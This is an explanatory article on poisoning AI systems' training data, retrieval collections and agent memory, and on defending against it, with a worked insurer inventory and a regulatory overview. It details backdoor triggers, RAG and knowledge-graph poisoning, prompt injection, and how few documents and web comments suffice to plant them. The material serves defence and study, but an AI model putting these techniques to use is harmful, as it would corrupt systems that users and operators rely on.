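# Poisoning and tampering with what AI systems know, and how to defend against it

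## Where an AI system keeps its knowledge and how it can be corrupted

An AI system such as a chatbot or a search assistant answers questions from stored information. Some of it is in the model, the mathematical function that produces the answer, and some is in documents and notes that other software gives the model when a question arrives. Poisoning means putting false or harmful material into data that the system will learn from, look up or remember. The attacker often doesn't need access to the program's code. It may be enough to edit a public web page, upload a file to a company's document store or send an email that an assistant will summarise.

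Most such systems are built around a language model, a program that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. Its knowledge can come from four stores: training data, parameters, a retrieval collection and agent memory. A corporate assistant may well have a retrieval collection and agent memory, which a model running on its own lacks.

### The four stores

Training data is the text and other material from which a model learns. A language model learns first from a very large body of text, much of it copied from the web, and then from smaller sets of example answers and of human judgements about which answers are better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, points out that attackers can target these later sets as well as the web text. Training data shapes the model's parameters, and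 the running model does not consult the data again, so deleting a bad file after training changes nothing until somebody retrains or otherwise alters the model. In an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 planted documents, a tiny share of the training data, were enough to put a hidden behaviour into a model of 13 billion parameters.

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training and encode what it has learned. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much they can hold in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models of different sizes on random data, which contains no patterns to generalise from, and found that memorisation stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters holds about 675 megabytes. Other estimates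 differ somewhat, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. The information is not stored in readable form, so an inspector cannot look up an entry in the model file and correct it. An attacker can change the parameters through the training data or by altering the file directly. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can also publish an altered copy for others to use.

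The facts stored in a model's parameters go out of date. They also exclude a company's private documents and may exclude obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* quotes a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Developers therefore often add a retrieval collection, a store of documents split into passages that the system searches before it answers. An edit to the collection, whether by the developer or an attacker, takes effect at the next search, with no retraining.

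Some retrieval collections are knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of two things and the relation between them. From "Cardiff, located in, Wales" and "Wales, contained in, United Kingdom", a system can conclude that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom. Because systems chain triples in this way, a small addition to the graph can change an answer. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the film *Manchester by the Sea*, which was shot in Massachusetts. One false link between Manchester and England completes a chain that leads the system to answer that the film was shot in the United Kingdom. In tests of this kind of attack on four graph-based systems, the search returned at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, although the language model did not always adopt it. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also easier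 to mislead.

An attacker may be able to corrupt the graph without editing it directly. In GraphRAG, a language model builds the graph by extracting things and their relations from ordinary documents, and *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes how small changes to the wording of those documents carry over into the graph.

Agent memory consists of notes that an AI assistant or agent saves in one session and uses in later ones. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for instance by browsing or sending email.) *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources for these notes: explicit instructions from the user, automatic summaries of conversations, observations the agent makes while working, and memories that other agents share. An agent that reads a manipulated web page can therefore save its content as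 a note, and that note can influence which tool the agent uses weeks later in an unrelated task. A check that examines one exchange at a time cannot connect the web page to the later tool choice.

### How a document reaches an answer

The usual way of using a retrieval collection is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model as material for its answer. The lookup relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, produced by a separate model, the encoder, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the procedure in two lines:

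R(q, D) = the k passages Dᵢ with the highest σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D is the collection, E is the encoder, and σ measures the similarity between two embeddings. The language model F then produces the answer y from the question, the retrieved passages, and the developer's instructions P.

Suppose a clothing shop has a collection of three passages, and a customer asks how long she has to return a coat. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, but in this invented example each has two, which roughly represent "about returns" and "about delivery". The question's embedding is (0.9, 0.1). To compute σ for a passage, the system multiplies each number in the question's embedding by the matching number in the passage's embedding and adds the results.

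| Passage | Embedding | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers may return unworn clothes within 30 days | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 |
| Refunds reach the customer's bank within a week | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.57 |
| Parcels leave the warehouse on weekdays | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.18 |

With k = 2, the system passes the first two rows to the model, which answers "30 days". Now an attacker adds a passage that gives a false return period and has the embedding (0.9, 0.1). It scores 0.82 and ranks first, which pushes the passage about refunds out of the top two. The model then receives two contradictory return periods.

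The procedure scores passages by how close their meaning is to the question, without checking whether they are true, so a false statement about returns scores as well as a true one. The attacker still has to make the planted passage rank high enough to be among the k retrieved, and it then has to influence the answer more than the other passages do. PoisonedRAG, a much-studied attack, uses a separate part of the planted text for each of these tasks. A defender can intervene before, during or after the search.

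### What attackers want

The return-period example is a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks both the question and the wrong answer. Other attackers want to make the system less accurate or less useful across a wide range of questions. Others want it to refuse legitimate questions. In the terms Vassilev and colleagues use, a chosen wrong answer violates the system's integrity, while an attack that denies people timely and reliable use of the system violates its availability.

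An attacker can make a system useless without causing refusals, which are easy to notice. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a hard failure, such as "I don't know", from a soft failure, in which the response is fluent and on topic but gives no definite answer. For example, when asked where the song "Hotel California" came from, a system in soft failure discusses the song at length and cites invented conflicts between sources as its reason for not answering. A monitor that counts refusals will miss this, and users will probably blame gaps in the collection.

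A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular word, phrase or circumstance, called the trigger, is present. The behaviour can be any of the harms above. The attacker benefits because the system still passes ordinary tests, which do not contain the trigger. Attackers usually implant backdoors in a model's parameters during training. Tran and colleagues also describe a version that does not change the model, in which the attacker plants documents that the search returns only when the question contains the trigger.

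Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows the questions in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on a fixed set of known questions from attacks that seek a broad effect, such as on all future questions about one company. Of the 64 attack studies it collects, 31 pursue a broad effect, but only 2 of the 56 defence studies address one. Success on a known list of questions may therefore be weak evidence that a defence protects a whole topic.

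Stealing stored knowledge, for example by getting a system to reveal private documents, is a different harm because it exposes the knowledge without corrupting it.

### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

An evasion attack leaves the system's stored knowledge unchanged. The attacker crafts a single input that the system mishandles, as when a spammer misspells a suspicious word to get one message past a filter. The system still handles other people's inputs as before. Poisoning, by contrast, affects the answers other people get and lasts until somebody removes the poisoned material. Backdoors in trained models can combine the two, because the attacker first corrupts the training data and later supplies an input that contains the trigger.

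Prompt injection is text containing instructions that a model follows against the wishes of the developer or user. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the system and indirect if it sits in a web page, email or document that the system later processes. Indirect injection overlaps with poisoning. Tran and colleagues observe that a document planted in a retrieval collection can act as false evidence, as material tied to a trigger or as a carrier of instructions. One document might do all three. If an agent copies an injected instruction into its memory, a one-off injection becomes a lasting form of poisoning.

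Usage of the term "poisoning" varies, which can mislead anyone comparing products or standards. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks in their glossary as attacks on training, but they also list "knowledge base poisoning" in RAG systems as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues put knowledge poisoning in a separate category from injected instructions. This suits defenders better, because a detector of prompt injection typically looks for commands, and the false return period is just a wrong number in an ordinary sentence. Xu and colleagues also say more generally that detecting injected instructions does not by itself prevent the poisoning of a collection.

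### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system produces what the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose an attacker tries to plant 100 notes in an agent's memory, the agent saves 40, and 30 of those later change its behaviour. The success rate is 30% if every note the attacker tried to plant counts as an attempt, but 75% if only saved notes count. Lin and colleagues warn against treating a rate based only on saved notes as the success rate for the whole attack.

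The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a defence wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 1%, a defence would flag 10,000 passages in a collection of a million harmless ones, and somebody would have to review them or lose them.

Both numbers also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. A filter that stops every attack in a published test set may stop far fewer once attackers have studied it. Vassilev and colleagues report that new defences often look very powerful but quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

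### The spam filter as an early case

Attackers tried to manipulate learning systems well before language models existed. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam classifiers. Related tests on spam filters go back to at least 2004. A Bayesian spam filter learns how often each word occurs in a user's spam and legitimate mail, and combines those frequencies to score each new message. Spammers had begun padding their messages with harmless words, and people in the industry disagreed about whether this "Bayesian poisoning" worked.

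John Graham-Cumming, of the project behind the free filter POPFile, tried two attacks on a spam filter and presented them at a conference at MIT in 2004. He wrote in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that adding random words to a short spam message failed, as the filter let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. In 2002, the programmer Paul Graham had given a reason to expect this. The words that count as innocent are those typical of one person's mail, such as friends' names, and a spammer does not know them.

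The other version obtained that information through a web bug in each message, a remote image that reports back when somebody opens the mail. A second Bayesian program used the reports to learn which added words had appeared in successful messages. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. The attack worked, but it was impractical because it needed so many messages per victim, and blocking remote images stopped it altogether.

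Both tests would now be called evasion, because they changed the messages but not the filter's learned frequencies. Graham-Cumming then attacked the frequencies themselves in 2006. He set up a filter that retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label, and tested it on 10,075 of his own emails. It caught 99.80% of the spam, with a false positive rate of 0.06%, or about four of 6,658 legitimate messages. He then fed it extra spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter word. The filter calculated each word's weight by dividing by the total amount of spam it had learned from, so every extra message made all genuine spam words look slightly less suspicious.

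With 341,700 extra messages, 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages (about 3%) got through. The false positive rate fell, so an owner watching only for wrongly blocked mail would have seen nothing wrong. The remedies were to delete rare words from the filter's database or to stop training the filter on its own classifications.

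## Listing the stores, who can write to them and what the rules require

Anyone who could send an email to Graham-Cumming's self-training spam filter could change what it had learned. Email was a write path, a route by which a person or program can add to or change a store of knowledge. To protect an AI system, a company first needs a list of the system's write paths. For each one, the list should record who controls it, what the company checks on entry, whom a bad entry would affect and how to undo that entry.

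### Tracing a store back to its writers

The simplest method is to start at a store and work backwards, identifying which program writes to it, where that program gets its material, and who can change that material. The permissions on a retrieval collection may show a single authorised writer, the indexing program. But if that program copies whatever it finds in a shared folder, and the folder synchronises with 900 employees' laptops, then all 900 employees can write to the collection, as can anyone who steals one of their passwords.

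Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they can control, which helps in checking the list for gaps. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, or resources such as documents and web pages that the system reads while it runs. Others have only query access, meaning they can put questions to the system. Query access also lets an attacker write to the stores if the system saves notes from conversations or trains on users' ratings.

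### A worked inventory

Suppose an insurance company gives its 600 claims handlers an assistant that drafts letters to customers and looks up policy terms and repair prices. The company downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 20,000 of its own letters. It also downloaded an encoder to produce the embeddings. The retrieval collection holds 500,000 passages: 200,000 from closed claim files, 130,000 from shared folders, 120,000 from policy documents and 50,000 from a vendor's list of repair prices. The assistant can search the web, and it keeps a separate memory for each handler. Every month the company trains the model again on answers that handlers rated highly.

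| Store | Write path | Who controls it | Check on entry | Who a bad entry affects | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Letters for fine-tuning | Two managers who choose them | Managers read a sample | All handlers | Remove the letters and retrain |
| Training data | Handlers' ratings | Any handler | None | All handlers, after the next monthly training | Delete the ratings and retrain from an earlier version |
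| Parameters | Download of the model and encoder | Outside developers | Comparison with the published hash | All handlers | Replace the model and repeat the fine-tuning, or replace the encoder and recompute the embeddings |
| Parameters | Change to the model file on the company's server | Three engineers | A second engineer's approval | All handlers | Restore a saved copy |
| Retrieval collection | Policy documents | Legal department | Legal review | Handlers who ask about that policy | Restore the previous version |
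| Retrieval collection | Closed claim files | Customers, garages and others who send in documents | Virus scan | Handlers with similar claims | Find and delete the passages |
| Retrieval collection | Shared folders | 900 employees | File type | Handlers who ask about that subject | Delete the file, then its passages in the index |
| Retrieval collection | Nightly price feed | Vendor | File format | Handlers of motor claims | Reload an earlier feed |
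| Agent memory | Notes from conversations | The handler, and anyone whose email the handler pastes in | None | That handler | Find and delete the notes |
| Agent memory | Saved results from web searches and other tools | Owners of the pages and files that the assistant opens | None | That handler | Find and delete the notes |

The table has no row for the downloaded model's original training data, because the company can neither see nor change it. Any poisoning in that data comes with the download. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a matching hash shows that the company received the file the publisher released. It doesn't show that the file is harmless, since a publisher who planted a backdoor would also publish a matching hash. Model signing adds evidence of who the publisher was. The company's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Vassilev and colleagues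 cite attacks in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Xu and colleagues describe attacks that plant a backdoor in the encoder, so that a trigger in the question makes the system retrieve the attacker's documents. The encoder is easy to overlook because it doesn't generate any of the answer.

### Write paths that are easy to miss

An employee who saves a spreadsheet in a synchronised folder probably doesn't think of it as publishing the file to 600 claims handlers. Old drafts and files from contractors reach the index in the same way. Deleting a file may not remove its text from the index, which holds its own copy.

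Automatic checks on vendor feeds usually look at the format, so they can miss a false repair price that is formatted correctly. Someone else can also gain control of an outside source. Vassilev and colleagues mention that publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace the pages.

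Web search becomes a write path when the assistant saves what it finds, so it belongs in an inventory of stores even though an unsaved result affects only one answer. The same is true of other tool results, such as the text that a program extracts from a scanned invoice. The assistant may save this material without the handler asking it to, and a garage that wants more business has a motive to put suitable text on its website or invoices.

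Companies tend to treat user feedback as a measure of quality, so they may overlook that it is also training data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) gives the early example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour changed quickly in 2016 because of its conversations with users. The insurer's ratings take a month to have an effect, which leaves the company time to check them if it decides to. Employees are also possible attackers. Hershkovitz lists insiders and corporate competitors alongside criminals and states.

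### Ranking the write paths

The insurer can't fix ten paths at once. It could rank them roughly by grading each path from 1 to 3 on three questions and multiplying the grades.

- Access: can only a few named employees write (1), any employee or a known supplier (2), or strangers (3)?
- Reach: would a bad entry affect one handler (1), handlers who ask about one subject (2), or everyone (3)?
- Undoing: can the company restore an earlier copy (1), must it find and delete individual entries (2), or must it retrain or replace a model (3)?

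| Write path | Access | Reach | Undoing | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handlers' ratings | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Downloaded model and encoder | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Closed claim files | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Letters for fine-tuning | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Shared folders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Notes from conversations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Saved web and tool results | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Price feed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
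| Model file on the server | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy documents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The ratings, which nobody checks, tie for first in the table. The model file on the server ranks second to last because the company already guards it well, though a security team would probably lock it first. Design choices also affect the risk. If the company let all handlers share one memory, the reach of a saved web result would rise from 1 to 3 and its product from 6 to 18.

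These products are judgements, and they leave out some factors. The price feed scores only 4 because the company can reload an earlier version in minutes. But if nobody notices a false price for three months, reloading the feed won't recover the overpayments. A path should move up the list, whatever its product, if somebody has an obvious financial reason to abuse it or if errors would stay hidden for long.

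Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 describe attacks that corrupt stored material before any search takes place, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies focus mainly on that stage. Those 4 cover controlling what enters the collection, recording where it came from or repairing the collection. Most of the other defences act later, when the poison is already in the store.

### What EU law requires

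The EU's AI Act is a binding law that explicitly names poisoning. Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data and model poisoning in "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers certain sensitive uses and regulated products. The summary at the head of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which has no legal force, lists both types of poisoning among the cyberattacks that providers should prevent.

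Article 15 narrowly defines data poisoning as an attempt to manipulate the training data set and model poisoning as an attempt to manipulate pre-trained components used in training. In the insurer's table, these definitions clearly cover only the letters, the ratings and the downloaded models. A more general sentence requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. That probably covers a stranger who plants a document in the retrieval collection. Whether it covers an employee, or a garage that sends a misleading invoice through the normal channel, is less clear. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operations.

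As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment. For AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

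A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The insurer therefore needs to establish whether the assistant's intended purpose makes it high-risk, and whether later changes, perhaps including the monthly retraining, count as significant. If the assistant is not high-risk, Article 15 places no duty on the company.

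The supplier of the underlying model may have binding duties sooner. Article 55 sets cybersecurity requirements for some general-purpose models, and its chapter has applied since 2 August 2025.

Article 15 contains no test for whether protection against poisoning is good enough, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare their system's accuracy, but a backdoored system can be highly accurate on ordinary questions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to narrow the gap between the law's terms and those of machine-learning research, to inform the standards, guidelines and benchmarks that would put the article into practice.

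Those standards are late. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

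### What standards and official advice ask for

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), has the most detailed list of duties. According to Wired-Gov, it builds on the UK government's code of practice and earlier guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. It is a standard, not a law, and does not give the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, but a customer or regulator could still ask a company to follow it.

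The standard assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators run it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. By fine-tuning the model, the insurer became a developer as well as an operator, and it is also the custodian of its claim files. Within each role, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

| Subject | Requirement | Recommendation |
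| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory and recovery | List all assets and the connections between them; create and test a recovery plan | Be able to restore a known good state |
| Public training data | Document where it came from and how the developer obtained it | Record the web address and the time of collection |
| User feedback | Repeat the data checks when feedback leads to a revised model | Document feedback as a source of training data |
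| Outside models | Run evaluations again before using a released model | Use independent security testers |
| Operation | Log the actions of the system and its users | Analyse the logs for signs of poisoning |

The row on public training data requires records because ETSI expects developers to discover poisoning after training, "if at all", and the records let them establish whether a reported attack reached their data. The weak point is recovery, because a company can meet every requirement in the first row without being able to restore a clean version.

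ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training datasets and doesn't name retrieval collections or agent memory. The duty to list assets and their connections is broad enough to include both, but a company that uses the standard as its only checklist could easily leave them out. The standard also requires "checks and sanitisation" of data without setting the share of poisoned items that a check must catch.

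The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary. It describes attacks, possible defences and the limits of those defences. It deliberately recommends no acceptable level of risk, because this depends on the use. Its most useful advice for the insurer is to treat a model as an untrusted component and limit the damage that a manipulated output could do. For example, the assistant might draft a payment while a separate program checks the amount against the policy. The taxonomy also gives each type of attack a reference number, which the insurer can add to its inventory so that other organisations know which attack it means.

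ETSI refers readers to two further public resources, both advisory, for finding gaps in the inventory: MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures for AI systems, and the AI Exchange from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

Article 15, the ETSI standard and the NIST taxonomy don't set a maximum attack success rate or a deadline for removing poisoned content, so the insurer has to choose its own limits. For instance, it might require staff to be able to remove a marked test file from the shared folders, the index and every handler's memory within four hours, and then time them doing it.

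## Screening training data

The developer could have screened the training data of the model that the insurer downloaded, and the insurer can still screen its own 20,000 letters. The less poison it takes to do harm, the stricter the screening has to be.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of it. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the attacker would have to plant 260 million. Because large models usually train on more data, this measure made them look harder to poison than small ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage is the right measure.

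The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data for each combination, and trained each version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

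Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. At a perplexity of 50, predicting the next token is on average as hard as picking from 50 equally likely ones.

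The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably damaged above that level. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

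13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens in total

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. Their share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch (the group of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters) made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then made fewer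 adjustments in response to poison. The finished backdoor was hard to notice, as a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the result. They also implanted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these runs puts the success rate at (2/n) raised to the power 0.9^β, where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. Under that formula, when n rises from 1,000 to 100,000,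 the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas would also fit the data. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, mattered much more than n. At the highest setting they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough.

These experiments give less evidence about whether a backdoor would reach the public. The researchers chose gibberish and language switching because both are easy to measure during training, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. When the researchers trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor's success rate dropped below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo after about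 100 such examples and almost to zero in Pythia. But that training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to oppose. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they had inserted theirs after the first stage of training.

### False medical facts

Unlike a backdoor, a false belief needs no trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*). Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers use to assess medical models.

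Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports a test in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles they used cost $5 to generate, and harmful content in the answers rose by 4.8%. The same researchers estimated that attacking a version of LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and less than $100, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. Both cases work out to 500 tokens per article and 0.001% of the data. The estimate therefore assumes that the number of articles must grow in proportion to the training set, which Souly's team found to be wrong for backdoors.

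Alber and colleagues screened the models' answers against a knowledge graph of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check's precision was 81.3%, so nearly one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. The check works only for subjects covered by such a graph, and it runs after training, when the false information is already in the model's parameters.

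### From a web comment to a training set

In both studies the researchers put the poison straight into the data. An outside attacker has to get it there through the open web, and most web text never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison would reach the training data if an attacker posted automated comments on other people's pages. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities: that a page can take the attacker's text, that the text is still there after a crawler saves the page and a program extracts its text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

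They started from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many training sets. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in the saved copies with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training set.

| Stage | Share that passes |
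| --- | --- |
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three rows multiply to about 5.5%, the share that survives filtering. The whole chain is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

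and an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final data must try about

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Automated commenting software could do that. The real number could be much lower, because the calculation includes the 96.6% of pages that have no comments. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 pages (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), if the crawler later visited them.

Other factors make the attack harder. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account, and moderators or spam filters would remove some of the attacker's posts. The target of 250 comes from Souly's experiments, where a poisoned document had 1,680 tokens. Two hundred and fifty comments of 37.5 words total fewer than 10,000 words, and nobody has shown that this is enough to plant a backdoor in a large model.

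Advertising almost never gets text into Common Crawl, though it looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the code, most advertisements appeared, but in frames from other websites, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. The little text that ended up in the page was automatic search suggestions and stray code.

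### What rewriting and instruction tuning remove

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages before training, to turn clumsy text into clean prose. This can also remove some kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph, planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of them. The trigger for a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7% of pages, although the harmful answer survived in 70%. Claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it will preserve a false statement in ordinary English about as faithfully as a true one.

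The researchers therefore planted such claims, favouring Boeing over Airbus for instance, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in new comparisons, before and after instruction tuning, which uses example conversations to teach a model to act as an assistant. The instruction data contained no poison. The table shows the percentage-point increase in this preference over a clean model of the same size, for two shares of poison.

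| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the higher share, the smallest model kept 40% of the bias after instruction tuning and the largest kept 14%. The test had only 20 comparisons for each pair of companies, so a remaining bias of two or three points may be due to chance. The trend may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger, particularly as Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models. In small models, at least, instruction tuning on clean data seems to remove much of a planted preference, even if nobody has detected it.

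### A fixed number or a share of the data

The columns for the untuned models are also relevant to the disagreement over whether to measure poison by its share of the training data or by its total amount. When poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the bias grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points as the models got larger. With about 40 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model received roughly 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest 520,000. If only the share mattered, the two should have been equally biased. The larger amount of poison probably explains part of the difference, although larger models may also learn more from each example.

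There is a different kind of damage for which the share does seem to be the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary, clean text as the share of poison in its training data grows. For a share ε they defined the damage as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

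with both perplexities measured on clean text. In models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where C is a constant and the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

The exponent surprised them because a simple argument gives a = 2. A fully trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth valley, where height is the model's error on clean text. Poison pushes the ball sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the height grows with the square of that distance, so the error grows with ε². They propose that this argument fails because training data is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, while one that gives them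 full weight also gives poison full weight. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, which produces fractional exponents.

They proved this for a simplified statistical model in which a number q, greater than 1, describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. There are two cases:

- a = q/(q + 2) if the data is limited relative to the number of quantities the model has to learn;
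- a = 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful.

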